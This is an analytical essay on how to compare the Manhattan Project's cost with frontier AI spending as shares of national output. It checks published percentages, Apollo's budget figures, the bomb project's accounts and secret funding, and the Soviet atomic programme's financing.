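# The cost of the Manhattan Project and of frontier AI as shares of national output

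## What the comparison measures and how to calculate it

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1946. In its most expensive year it used about 0.4 percent of US national output. Writers on artificial intelligence now compare that share with spending on data centers, the warehouses of specialised computers on which companies train and run AI models. They usually claim that AI spending has matched or passed it. Fortune (2025) reported an estimate by the business blogger Paul Kedrosky that put AI data center spending near 2 percent of US output, about five times the Manhattan Project's share. Others compare dollar amounts. TechRadar, citing a Reuters report, compared nearly $1.6 trillion of AI investment since 2013 with roughly $36 billion, adjusted for inflation, for the whole Manhattan Project.

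Claims like these mix two questions: how large the effort is relative to the national economy, and who can pay for it. Dividing the spending by national output largely answers the first question but helps much less with the second. The US government paid for the bomb and could tax and borrow to do so. Companies and their investors pay for most of the AI effort, and their revenue, cash and credit limit what they can spend.

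The second question has practical relevance because single firms could spend sums on this scale. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) calculate that 0.4 percent of today's US output is about $122 billion a year. According to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026), Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent $359 billion in 2025 on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment (capital expenditure). That is an average of about $90 billion each.

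### National output, and what a share of it means

National output here means gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all final goods and services a country produces in a year. Counting only final goods and services avoids double counting. A memory chip that goes into a server is counted once, in the server's price, and the server counts as final because a data center owner buys it to use for years. Sutch's *National Income and Product Accounts* describes the American accounts as a measure of the total value of the economy's output. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which keeps these accounts, periodically revises the whole historical record, so careful writers can correctly use slightly different GDP figures for 1945.

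In this comparison, a share of GDP is spending divided by GDP, and the spending need not be part of the country's production. When an American company buys processors made abroad, statisticians add the purchase to investment and subtract it as an import, so it adds almost nothing to American GDP. This matters for AI because, according to the method note to Epoch AI's estimate of data center investment, recent growth in American spending on computers closely tracks net imports of graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. Saying that AI spending equals 2 percent of GDP is therefore different from saying that AI accounts for 2 percent of GDP, and only the first claim belongs in a comparison with the Manhattan Project.

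### What to count, in which years, where, and whether anyone has paid

Most disagreements between published shares come from choices that their authors made before doing any division.

The largest of these is what to count. Epoch AI adds up data center construction, networking equipment, and above-trend spending on computers in the United States. It projects the 2015 to 2022 trend in computer spending forward and attributes only the excess to AI, because American businesses bought plenty of computers before the AI boom and would have kept buying them. The economics newsletter Apricitas counts all investment in data centers, computers and software, and arrives at about 3.5 percent of US GDP. Because that total includes payroll software and office laptops, it is a fair measure of digital investment but a poor one to compare with the cost of the Manhattan Project.

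Kedrosky's estimate used a different method, which Wccftech (2025) describes. He began with the annualised data center revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, which was $156 billion. He then assumed that Nvidia receives half of all AI capital expenditure in the United States, which gives $312 billion for 2025. That total already includes Nvidia's sales, because data center owners' spending pays for the chips, so adding chip sales to data center spending counts the chips twice. The $312 billion is only about 1 percent of US GDP. Reaching a figure near 2 percent requires a further step beyond counting the spending itself, and the Manhattan Project's 0.4 percent includes no such step.

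The share also depends on which years are counted. A peak-year share is a programme's spending in its most expensive year divided by GDP that year. An average share is the programme's total cost divided by the combined GDP of all the years it ran. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), a Congressional Research Service report, estimates that the Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion over five fiscal years. The project's peak-year share was 0.4 percent, and its average share over 1942 to 1946 was about 0.2 percent.

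One figure in circulation is wrong because it divides the Manhattan Project's whole cost by a single year's output. In *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, the investor Tunguz states that each historical figure in his table is the spending of one peak year. But he lists the Manhattan Project as "1945, $36B, 0.9%", and $36 billion is the inflation-adjusted cost of the entire project, the same number that TechRadar gives. The error more than doubles the project's share of output, which weakens his own point by making AI look smaller in comparison.

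A Brookings paper described in EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) projects that American AI infrastructure will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 through 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP. The comparable figure for the Manhattan Project is its average of 0.2 percent, not the 0.4 percent of its peak year. Most of the eight years are still in the future, so the AI average is largely a forecast.

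Comparisons often divide spending by the GDP of a country where only part of the money is spent. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing*, puts the capital expenditure of the hyperscalers, the handful of companies that run the largest cloud data centers, at 1.4 percent of American GDP in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that about 70 percent of the market for data center network switches is American, and describes that fraction as consistent with where the hyperscalers spend. If so, about 30 percent of their capital expenditure is outside the United States. Dividing their total by American GDP is still a reasonable measure of how much American firms are investing, but it overstates how much is being invested in the United States. Worldwide projections are even less suited to comparison with American GDP. Fortune's article also cites a McKinsey projection of $6.7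 trillion for new data centers between 2025 and 2030, which should be divided by world output.

The last distinction is between money spent and money committed, which means promised or contracted for future spending. When the Axios report appeared in February 2026, the four companies it covered had spent $359 billion in 2025 and planned to spend around $650 billion in 2026. Government programmes involve more stages. NASA's *Historical Data Book* (2023) separates the money Congress appropriates, the money the agency obligates by signing contracts, and the money it finally disburses, often several years later. Each of the three can correctly be called "NASA's spending", but they can differ widely in a year of fast growth or decline.

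### Three ways to bring an old cost up to date

To say what the Manhattan Project would cost "in today's money", a writer has to decide what to hold constant.

The most familiar method adjusts for inflation. The GDP price index, which tracks the prices of everything the economy produces, rose from 9.12 in 1945 to 128.99 in 2025, according to FRED's *Gross domestic product (implicit price deflator)*. That is about a 14-fold increase, which makes the project's $2.2 billion worth about $31 billion today. Tunguz used consumer prices and got $36 billion. Both figures are less than half of what one large technology company now spends on capital in a year.

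A second method applies the project's share of output in its peak year, 0.4 percent, to today's economy, which gives Berg and Ho's figure of $122 billion. That figure covers one year and the $31 billion covers five, so comparing them directly understates the gap between the methods. In the peak year, 0.4 percent of an economy of roughly $220 billion was a little under $900 million. That is about $12 billion after adjusting for inflation, a tenth of what the share method gives.

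The factor of ten is economic growth. Measured in dollars, American GDP has grown about 140-fold since 1945. Rising prices account for a factor of 14, and growth in the quantity of goods and services accounts for the remaining factor of 10. Price adjustment removes only the first. This is right for an individual buying bread, because a loaf is the same product in both years, but for a national project it misses most of what made the project large, which is how much smaller the economy was at the time.

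MeasuringWorth's *Choosing the Best Indicator to Measure Relative Worth*, a guide from a website of historical price and output data, uses the example of the Empire State Building, which cost $41 million in 1931. That is equivalent to $491 million in 2009 when adjusted for prices, or $7.6 billion as the same share of GDP. The guide recommends the share of GDP for measuring how important a project was to the country. MeasuringWorth's *Glossary of Terms* describes this measure as opportunity cost in terms of the economy's total output, meaning what society gave up to have the thing. People who work on these comparisons distrust household prices as a general-purpose measure. Williamson and Cain subtitled their essay *Defining Measures of Worth* "Most are better than the CPI", referring to the consumer price index.

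The choice of measure changes the AI comparison. By TechRadar's figures, $1.6 trillion for AI and $36 billion for the Manhattan Project, AI investment is about 44 times as large. But the project's original cost of $2.2 billion was about 1 percent of American output in 1945, and 1 percent of a year's output is now about $300 billion. As a share of output, the ratio is closer to five to one. That ratio counts the full $1.6 trillion, some of which may have been spent outside the United States.

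A third method holds the share of government spending constant. The Congressional Research Service puts the Manhattan Project at 1 percent of federal outlays in its peak year. The Wikipedia article *Budget of NASA* gives NASA's $24.9 billion as 0.35 percent of federal spending in 2025, which implies a federal total of about $7.1 trillion. One percent of that is $71 billion. This is well below $122 billion because federal spending was a larger share of GDP during the war. If the project was 1 percent of outlays and 0.4 percent of GDP, outlays must have been around 40 percent of GDP, compared with less than a quarter today.

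The budget share is a good measure of political priority, and a government considering paying for an AI programme itself would naturally use it. It has no meaning for a company, where the nearest equivalent is capital expenditure as a share of revenue. The share of GDP is the best of the three for measuring the size of the effort, because it works for both public and private money. However, it does not account for the fact that a rich country can give up 0.4 percent of its output with less hardship than a poor one.

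### Apollo: 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 percent

The Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969, is often compared with the Manhattan Project, and its figures show that correctly calculated shares can differ widely. The Congressional Research Service gives Apollo's peak-year share as 0.4 percent of GDP, the same as the Manhattan Project's. Berg and Ho write that NASA received around 0.8 percent of GDP at the peak of Apollo, or about $244 billion a year today.

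Part of the difference arises because NASA's spending also covered work other than Apollo, such as robotic probes and aircraft research. According to the Service, Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in fiscal year 1966. The GDP table in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Historical Tables*, a companion to the federal budget, gives output of $757.2 billion for that fiscal year. NASA's $4.5 billion is 0.6 percent of that, which leaves the gap between 0.6 and 0.8 percent unexplained.

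The outlays table in the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables* (the same series, published under the office's earlier name) lists $5,933 million for NASA in 1966, which is 0.78 percent of GDP. So Epoch's figure is sound, and the Service's NASA total is too small.

Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, found the reason while rebuilding Apollo's accounts from NASA's budget submissions. NASA then had three main accounts: research and development, construction of facilities, and administration. Dreier points out in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (2019) that the "NASA Total" column in the table behind the Service's figures covers only research and development. A copy of the table in American Spacecraft's *Appendix H* has $4,511.6 million in that column for 1966 and $2,967.4 million for Apollo, which round to the Service's $4.5 billion and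 $3.0 billion.

Here are the candidates for fiscal year 1966, each divided by the same $757.2 billion.

| What the figure covers | Millions of dollars | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, research and development account | 2,967 | 0.39% |
| NASA, research and development account only | 4,512 | 0.60% |
| NASA, all accounts, appropriated by Congress | 5,175 | 0.68% |
| NASA, all accounts, obligated in contracts | 5,351 | 0.71% |
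| NASA, all accounts, paid out | 5,933 | 0.78% |

A little under half of the gap between $4.5 billion and $5.9 billion comes from the missing accounts, and the rest comes from timing. In fiscal 1966 NASA paid out $758 million more than Congress appropriated for that year, because bills were arriving for contracts it had signed earlier. For facilities, Congress appropriated $60 million and NASA disbursed $572 million, mostly for buildings it had ordered when the programme was expanding. Appropriations for that year are therefore far less than what NASA actually spent on construction.

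The 0.4 percent for Apollo itself is also somewhat low, because it leaves out the space centers and the salaries of the civil servants who worked in them. Dreier puts Apollo's direct costs at $20.6 billion and its full cost at $25.8 billion, a quarter more. If those overheads were spread evenly across the years, Apollo's peak-year share would be closer to 0.5 percent. They surely weren't, but 0.5 percent is still a better estimate of the Moon programme's burden than either published number. The 0.8 percent is right for the whole agency, so comparing it with the Manhattan Project's 0.4 percent means comparing an agency with a single programme.

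Dreier's figure for the full cost of Apollo, spread over fourteen fiscal years, averages 0.22 percent of output, almost exactly the Manhattan Project's average share. The most obvious difference between the two projects is that Apollo lasted nearly three times as long, which neither a peak nor an average share shows.

The method of updating costs also matters for Apollo, though less than for the bomb. In a spreadsheet accompanying his article, Dreier puts the whole lunar effort, including the preparatory robotic probes and Gemini flights, at $28 billion in the money of the time. That becomes $326 billion when adjusted for prices and $717 billion when scaled to the same share of today's output. The share method gives about twice as much as the price adjustment, compared with ten times as much for the Manhattan Project. The gap is smaller partly because the economy has had twenty fewer years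 to grow, and partly because Dreier uses a price index that NASA designed for aerospace projects, whose costs have risen faster than prices in general. The economy-wide index would put Apollo's own $25.8 billion at around $195 billion today, compared with Dreier's $309 billion.

NASA was about twice the size of the Manhattan Project as a share of GDP, but more than four times as large as a share of the federal budget. It took 4.4 percent of federal outlays in 1966, which was more than the Manhattan Project's share, as CBS News' *Apollo 11* reports from Dreier's work. The Manhattan Project took 1 percent. Federal spending in 1966 was 18 percent of GDP, less than half the wartime level, so the same share of GDP made up a larger share of the budget.

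### Testing a published share

Most published comparisons give enough detail for a reader to run the following checks in a few minutes.

- Set each year's spending against GDP in that same year. If the top of the fraction is a programme's whole cost, the bottom should be the summed output of all the years it ran.
- Match the geography. Spending located in the United States goes over American GDP and worldwide spending over world GDP. The worldwide budget of an American company fits neither exactly, and the author should say so.
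- Look for chips counted twice. A data center's cost already includes its processors, so Nvidia's sales cannot be added on top.
- Find the years, and whether they are fiscal or calendar, past or forecast. A peak belongs beside a peak and an average beside an average, and money already paid should not stand next to a commitment as if the two were the same.

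## The Manhattan Project's share of American output

The federal government began funding atomic research in February 1940 with $6,000, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the Energy Department's short history of the bomb. By August 1944 the Army was spending $111 million a month. The official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the project at the start of 1947, lists the Army's monthly spending, and the historian Stan Norris copied the figures into a comment under Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Here are those figures by calendar year, beside the Bureau of Economic Analysis's current estimates of GDP.

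| Year | Spending, millions of dollars | GDP, billions of dollars | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 (from August) | 16 | 166 | 0.01% |
| 1943 | 345 | 203 | 0.17% |
| 1944 | 939 | 224 | 0.42% |
| 1945 | 610 | 228 | 0.27% |
| 1946 | 281 | 228 | 0.12% |
| All five years | 2,191 | 1,049 | 0.21% |

Writers quote the project's cost as either $1.89 billion or $2.2 billion, and both are right. The lower figure covers spending through the end of 1945 and comes from a separate set of accounts arranged by site, which differs by about 1 percent from the $1.91 billion in the monthly figures for the same period. The higher figure also includes 1946, when the Army still ran the plants after the war. By the end of August 1945, the month of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the project had spent $1.75 billion according to the monthly figures, or about four-fifths of the $2.2 billion.

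These accounts yield four different shares of output, all of them correct.

Manhattan Project spending was highest in calendar year 1944, at $939 million, or 0.42 percent of American output. Using the costliest twelve months instead, from April 1944 to March 1945, barely changes the share, because spending in that period was $946 million.

Annualising the busiest months gives about 0.5 percent of American output. Spending reached $100 million a month by mid-1944, according to *The Manhattan Project*, or $1.2 billion a year. August 1944 alone annualises to 0.6 percent, but spending was $74 million in July and $71 million in September, so some large bills probably happened to fall due in August. The average for the three months annualises to a little under 0.5 percent. Because these rates measure spending at its peak, they can fairly be compared with a company's latest quarter multiplied by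 four, but not with its full year.

The average share over the five years is only 0.21 percent, because the slow months at either end pull it down.

The Manhattan Project's total cost of $2.2 billion equaled 0.96 percent of American output in 1945. In every year, the project's spending was less than half that share of output.

### The peak year was 1944

The Congressional Research Service, the source of the familiar 0.4 percent figure, says in a table note that the project's peak year was 1946. The nuclear weapons cost study that Brookings, a Washington research institute, completed in 1998 gives 1944. Both took their numbers from the official history, whose monthly spending figures show that 1944 is correct. The Army spent more than three times as much that year as in 1946.

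The Service's two percentages, 0.4 percent of GDP and 1.0 percent of federal outlays, may therefore also be wrong. The historical tables published with the federal budget put outlays at $91.3 billion in fiscal 1944, $92.7 billion in fiscal 1945 and $55.2 billion in fiscal 1946. Fiscal years then ran from July to June and took the name of the year in which they ended, so the monthly figures must be totaled by fiscal year to match.

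| Spending period | Budget year used for outlays and GDP | Spending, millions of dollars | Share of outlays | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar 1944 | Fiscal 1944 | 939 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Calendar 1946 | Fiscal 1946 | 281 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| July 1943 to June 1944 | Fiscal 1944 | 730 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| July 1944 to June 1945 | Fiscal 1945 | 857 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| July 1945 to June 1946 | Fiscal 1946 | 356 | 0.6% | 0.2% |

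The figures for calendar 1944 reproduce both published percentages, while no version of the 1946 figures comes near them. The Service almost certainly used 1944 in its calculations and wrote the wrong year in its note.

The table also shows a smaller flaw in the 1.0 percent figure, which comes only from dividing calendar-year spending by fiscal-year outlays. When both cover the same months, the project's most expensive fiscal year is 1945, when it accounted for 0.9 percent of outlays. Its share of GDP rounds to 0.4 percent either way, so that figure still works as a yardstick.

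### Most of the money built factories

A bomb needs a few kilograms of either uranium-235 or plutonium, and most of the project's money went on making these two rare materials. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so a factory has to separate it using a tiny difference in weight. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. A reactor, which the project's scientists called a pile, makes it from ordinary uranium, and a chemical plant then extracts it.

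The Army put its uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and its plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington. Scientists designed the bombs at Los Alamos, New Mexico. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) combines the site accounts with a split of each cost into "plant" and "operations". The last column of the table below gives construction estimates from December 1942.

| Site or purpose | Cost to end of 1945, millions of dollars | Share of total | Plant, millions of dollars | 1942 estimate, millions of dollars |
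|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, total | 1,188 | 63% | 883 | |
| – Gaseous diffusion plant (K-25) | 512 | 27% | 458 | 150 |
| – Electromagnetic plant (Y-12) | 478 | 25% | 301 | 10 |
| – Thermal diffusion plant (S-50) | 16 | 1% | 11 | |
| – Headquarters, utilities and laboratories | 183 | 10% | 113 | |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% | 340 | 100 |
| Uranium and other special materials | 103 | 5% | 21 | |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% | 37 | |
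| Other research and development | 70 | 4% | 63 | |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% | 23 | |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% | 1,382 | |

Los Alamos, where most popular accounts of the bomb are set, accounted for 4 percent of the spending. Plant accounted for 73 percent of the total. The official history does not define "plant", but Wellerstein guesses that it covers construction and large one-off purchases, with wages and electricity under operations. That fits K-25 and Hanford, where plant was nearly 90 percent of the cost, but it fits less well with the research line, where plant is 91 percent. Counting no research spending as plant would lower the overall figure only to 70 percent, so most of the project's cost was what a company would now call capital expenditure.

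The cost of a single bomb is hard to state because the factories that made the material for the first bombs could go on to make more. Brookings divides the wartime spending by the four devices the project had produced by August 1945 and gets $5 billion each in 1996 dollars, but the next bomb would have cost far less than that average.

### Several routes at once

In May 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research office, asked his section leaders to recommend ways of making bomb material regardless of cost. They considered four methods. Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, which the lighter atoms pass through slightly more often. The electromagnetic method bends a beam of charged uranium atoms in a magnetic field, where the lighter ones take a tighter curve. A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier atoms drift outwards. The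 fourth method was the plutonium pile. The section leaders could not decide which was best and recommended all four, as Gosling recounts.

That November the Army dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing from vibration, and sent the other three methods straight to full-scale construction without the usual pilot plants. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, explained why in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945). The planners expected difficulties to force them to abandon at least one method. Each met great difficulties, but the engineers overcame them, and none became so much better that the Army could safely drop the others. In the summer of 1944 Groves added a small plant that used another method, thermal diffusion, to feed partly enriched uranium to Y-12.

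The Manhattan Project cost far more than the early estimates. In November 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million. According to the Congressional Research Service, the original estimate for the whole project was $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Spending by the end of 1944 was $1.3 billion, nearly nine times as much.

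*Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (Bush, 1942), which Bush sent to the vice president, the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff, contains the most detailed early figures. It put the cost of the whole programme, including operating costs, at around $400 million, of which the Army already had $85 million. (Gosling writes that Roosevelt approved $500 million on the basis of this report, but the sums in it add up to $400 million.) Bush warned that unknown factors ruled out even an approximate estimate, and the final cost was more than five times his figure.

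His report gives two reasons why the estimate had risen since June. Physicists now thought an efficient bomb would need about 25 kilograms of material, up from between 5 and 10, and delivering bombs at a steady rate would take much larger plants. The June figures had also been based on the hope of narrowing four methods to one or two within six months. By December three remained, and Bush did not think it safe to drop another.

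The rest of the growth came from plants that cost more to build than he had estimated. K-25 and Hanford each cost 3 to 3.5 times his estimate. Y-12 cost 30 times his estimate because he had budgeted for only a small plant to supply 100 grams a day for experiments. His reviewers had recommended that plant and doubted that the electromagnetic method could ever produce enough for a weapon. The Army built a full factory instead, which accounts for about a third of the overrun on the three main plants. Heavy water, a backup in case graphite failed as a reactor material, was the only item that cost less to build than he had estimated.

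By the end of 1945, Hanford and the three uranium plants had together cost about $1.4 billion. Each of the three main routes cost between $390 million and $512 million, so pursuing the others as insurance added roughly $900 million to $1 billion, about half of what the project had spent by then.

Building only one route to the bomb would have saved the Army well under half the cost, and the risk of having no bomb before the war ended would have been much higher. In December 1942 the reviewers gave gaseous diffusion the best overall chance of success. If the Army had built only that, it would have been in serious trouble by the summer of 1944, when engineers still had no satisfactory barrier for K-25 and the plant risked becoming a "white elephant", in the words of *The Manhattan Project*. Y-12 was also breaking down at the time, and Hanford was short of uranium fuel. A single route would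 also have needed a bigger plant than the one the Army built, because by 1945 the uranium plants were working in series, with K-25 and S-50 supplying Y-12.

Haste also added to the project's cost. Engineers fixed the designs of the factories before research on the processes was finished, and without pilot plants they discovered many faults only when they switched on the full-sized machinery. Gosling describes intermittent shutdowns and endless troubleshooting. Nobody has worked out how much this added, and the accounts do not separate it from the cost of the parallel routes.

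### Workers, electricity and missing costs

Dollar figures from a war economy need some checking against physical resources, because the government controlled prices and allocated scarce materials. Bush wrote in his report that unless the project received the highest priority for materials, equipment and personnel, delays might make it pointless to continue as a wartime effort.

The project's employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, according to Army personnel records published by Wellerstein. The American labour force was then around 55 million, so the project employed about 0.2 percent of it, half the project's share of GDP. The lower share of employment is not surprising, because the count covers the project's own contractors and leaves out most of the people who made the pumps, magnets and steel those contractors bought.

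Far more people passed through the project in total. Contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, equal to a little over 1 percent of the labour force if nobody was hired twice. Construction crews turned over at 20 percent a month at Hanford and 17 percent at Oak Ridge. The project had plenty of money at this stage but still struggled to keep its sites staffed. Workers who resigned from Hanford most often cited illness, while others blamed working conditions or left for another job.

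Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, calculates that Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours of electricity in August 1945, or 0.9 percent of national generation. That is more than twice the project's peak share of GDP. Spending peaked in 1944, while contractors were still building and equipping the factories, and power use peaked a year later, when the factories were running. Many accounts put Oak Ridge's share of national electricity at one-seventh. That number comes from the memoirs of Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who managed the district under Groves. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power agency that supplied the site. Oak Ridge's full electrical capacity was about an eighth of the Authority's.

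The total excludes some costs. Brookings leaves out $76 million that the Army Air Forces spent on Project Silverplate, which modified 46 B-29 bombers to carry atomic bombs, trained the crews and supported their base in the Pacific. That figure is in 1996 dollars and equals less than $7 million in the money of the time, so comparing it directly with the project's wartime cost, which gives 4 percent, overstates its share.

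Silverplate's $76 million probably does not include the price of the aircraft. At about $640,000 per B-29, the 46 planes would add some $29 million. Together, the modifications and planes would raise the $2.2 billion by less than 2 percent, and the peak-year share would still round to 0.4 percent.

### The bomb, the bomber and the war

The B-29 programme as a whole cost more than the Manhattan Project. In a comment under his article on the project's price, Wellerstein multiplies the same $640,000 unit price by the 3,970 planes built and gets about $2.5 billion. The estimate is rough, since he took the unit price from Wikipedia, but it leaves out the aircraft's expensive development, which could only raise the total.

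Some other types of weapon cost more than the bomb. In 1996 dollars, Brookings puts the bomb's cost at $20 billion up to August 1945, compared with $24 billion for small arms without ammunition, $31.5 billion for conventional bombs, mines and grenades, and $64 billion for tanks. Norris cites a Pentagon figure of $288 billion for the whole war, in dollars of the time. The $1.75 billion spent on the bomb by the end of August 1945 is 0.6 percent of that, and the full $2.2 billion, including the post-war months, is just under 0.8 percent.

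These comparisons help explain how the country could spend 0.4 percent of its output on the project without most people noticing. The federal government was already spending about 40 percent of GDP, nearly all of it on the war. The project mostly competed with tanks and aircraft for money that Congress had already approved or was about to approve, and hardly at all with schools or household spending. A peacetime government would have to take the same share of output from more visible uses.

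### Money without the usual limits

Bush wanted to skip the usual step of asking Congress for the money before signing contracts. In December 1942, he told Roosevelt that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" of the work (Wellerstein 2013, *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*). Early research money came from funds the president could spend at his discretion.

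Bush's report proposed that the Army commit and spend money on the construction phase before Congress voted it, the reverse of the normal order. The Army's Chief of Engineers would sign contracts for more than he had, pay them from any account he controlled, and refill those accounts after the vote. The government would also cover contractors against any loss, including from lawsuits. Private firms therefore bore almost none of the financial risk of building unproven factories.

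Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson described the Manhattan Project's funding in his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). The money came from appropriations for the Corps of Engineers and from a fund called "Expediting Production", which he supervised. When the fund ran short in February 1945, he asked a House subcommittee for permission to move other War Department money into it. He told the members in closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, and declined to answer several other questions. The monthly accounts put the total at nearly $1.4 billion by the end of January, so the figure he gave them was out of date or too low.

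By early 1944 the project needed more money than quiet transfers could supply. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how War Department officials obtained $800 million from the leaders of Congress under the same heading of "expediting production". Edmondson attributes the change to fear that Germany was ahead. The cost must have mattered too, since the project spent more in the first five months of 1944 than in all of 1943.

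Groves lists seven members of Congress whom Roosevelt allowed the War Department to tell about the project's general purpose: four senators, the Speaker of the House and the two House floor leaders. Other members knew that a large secret project existed, because Patterson and the Army chief of staff had mentioned it privately when asking for money, and constituents kept telling their representatives stories of waste. The Truman Committee, the Senate's inquiry into war spending, tried to inspect Hanford, but the War Department refused.

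Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee for military appropriations, was the most persistent questioner. In February 1945 he told Patterson that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson replied that it was the department's most important project and that he himself did not know its nature. Two friendlier congressmen suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads, housing and industrial buildings, and Patterson recommended doing so. By then the project had spent more than three times Bush's original estimate.

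Wellerstein argues that this secrecy hid the overruns, and the record supports him. The cost rose from $400 million to about $2 billion without Congress ever having to decide publicly whether the bomb was still worth it. According to Gosling, secrecy also freed Groves from ordinary politics, and he could count on the money as long as the White House backed him.

But secrecy probably explains less than it seems to. Edmondson searched the floor debates on the 1944 spending bill and found hardly any challenge even to the parts that were not secret. A Congress approving more than $90 billion a year for a war was unlikely to stop a project that the president, the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff all called vital. Secrecy certainly removed the need to justify each increase, and with it the chance that someone would ask whether the Army still needed all its routes to a bomb.

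Engel eventually got to see Oak Ridge with a few other congressmen. According to Groves, the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money. Edmondson advises treating some of Groves's stories with skepticism.

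## The Soviet bomb programme's share of a poorer economy

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Its economy was much smaller than the American one and the war had ruined a good part of it, so a programme of similar size would have taken a larger share of national output. The surviving accounts are not good enough to calculate that share by simply dividing cost by output, as one can for the Manhattan Project. A rough estimate is about 0.5 percent of annual output in the years before the test and about 1 percent in the early 1950s, when the country was building an arsenal. Either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

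### Funding "by actual need"

Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put the bomb programme under a Special Committee chaired by Lavrentii Beria, his commissar for internal affairs. The committee could give orders to any ministry (Shamberg, *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, 2001). Its executive arm, the First Chief Directorate, ran the laboratories and plants.

In *Мобилизация и конкуренция в советском атомном проекте* ("Mobilisation and Competition in the Soviet Atomic Project"), the historian Evgeny Artemov (2019) reconstructs the programme's financial rules from published archival documents. He writes that the money came from a budget heading called "special expenditures" and that "actual need" determined the amount. The finance ministry had no say in this and was told how much to set aside. Enterprises working for the programme drew on a special credit line at the State Bank, which the budget later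 repaid. Builders could start on a site before anyone had approved a design or a cost estimate.

In a planned economy, a factory needed an allocation of steel or machinery from the planners as well as the money to buy it, so the programme's priority in materials probably mattered more than its credit line. Gosplan, the state planning committee, automatically entered the programme's requests in the national plans for metal, fuel, electricity and equipment. Orders to suppliers carried a diagonal red stripe, and the managers who received them knew the penalties for failing to deliver. Beria needed no vote to fund the programme, whereas Vannevar Bush had wanted the US Army to sign contracts before Congress voted the money.

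Some limits remained, mostly because several members of the committee, including Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of Gosplan, were also responsible for the rest of the economy. Artemov (2020), in *Слагаемые успеха советского Атомного проекта* ("Components of the Success of the Soviet Atomic Project"), quotes a complaint by Avraamii Zavenyagin, a senior manager of the programme. Zavenyagin said that when his colleagues proposed new construction, Beria swore at them for spending too much and told them to keep within the five-year plan.

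Zavenyagin was speaking in July 1953 at a Communist Party meeting that denounced Beria after his arrest, so he had every reason to make Beria look bad. Still, excessive thrift would be an odd charge to invent against the head of a programme with a nearly open budget. *Providing for Defense* (Harrison 2001) also offers some independent support for the story, mentioning that Mikhail Pervukhin, the minister for the chemical industry, had to fight Voznesensky for more resources for uranium. The committee also knew that managers padded their requests, and often told them to carry out extra tasks from their own "internal reserves".

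### Why the accounts give no percentage

Soviet prices distort the figures for both the programme's spending and national output, because the government set prices by decree and they could differ greatly from what goods cost to make. Harrison puts the whole defence effort in 1942 at 33 percent of national product at the prices then in force, but 61 percent at 1937 costs. The two calculations define national product slightly differently, but most of the gap comes from prices, because food had become extremely expensive while weapons had become cheaper to make. The atomic programme's share could plausibly change by a similar factor.

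Wages distort the total in both directions. According to Artemov, prisoners, prisoners of war and deported people at first made up more than half of the workers building the atomic plants, and they received extra food and shorter sentences for good work. The money spent on them understates what their labour could have produced elsewhere. Scientists and technicians earned far more than people in similar jobs outside the programme. A student on a placement at the bomb design laboratory received 1,000 rubles a month plus a 75 percent supplement, nearly three times the average Soviet wage.

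Other ministries also carried part of the cost. Boris Vannikov, who headed the First Chief Directorate, also became minister of agricultural machine-building in 1946. Shamberg explains that this ministry had inherited munitions plants and research facilities that the atomic programme could use. Artemov concludes that suppliers' investment cannot be estimated from the available data, and that the number of people they employed on atomic work cannot be specified more precisely than hundreds of thousands.

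The Soviet leaders may not have known the full cost. Harrison thinks they would have found it hard to be sure of their total defence spending, because the people who knew how much of a factory's work was military were several levels below them. He also finds support in the archives for the economist Peter Wiles's suspicion that Soviet statisticians disliked falsifying totals and preferred to scatter a secret item among misleading subheadings. When planners drew up the atomic programme for 1950 to 1954, they did not calculate its running costs.

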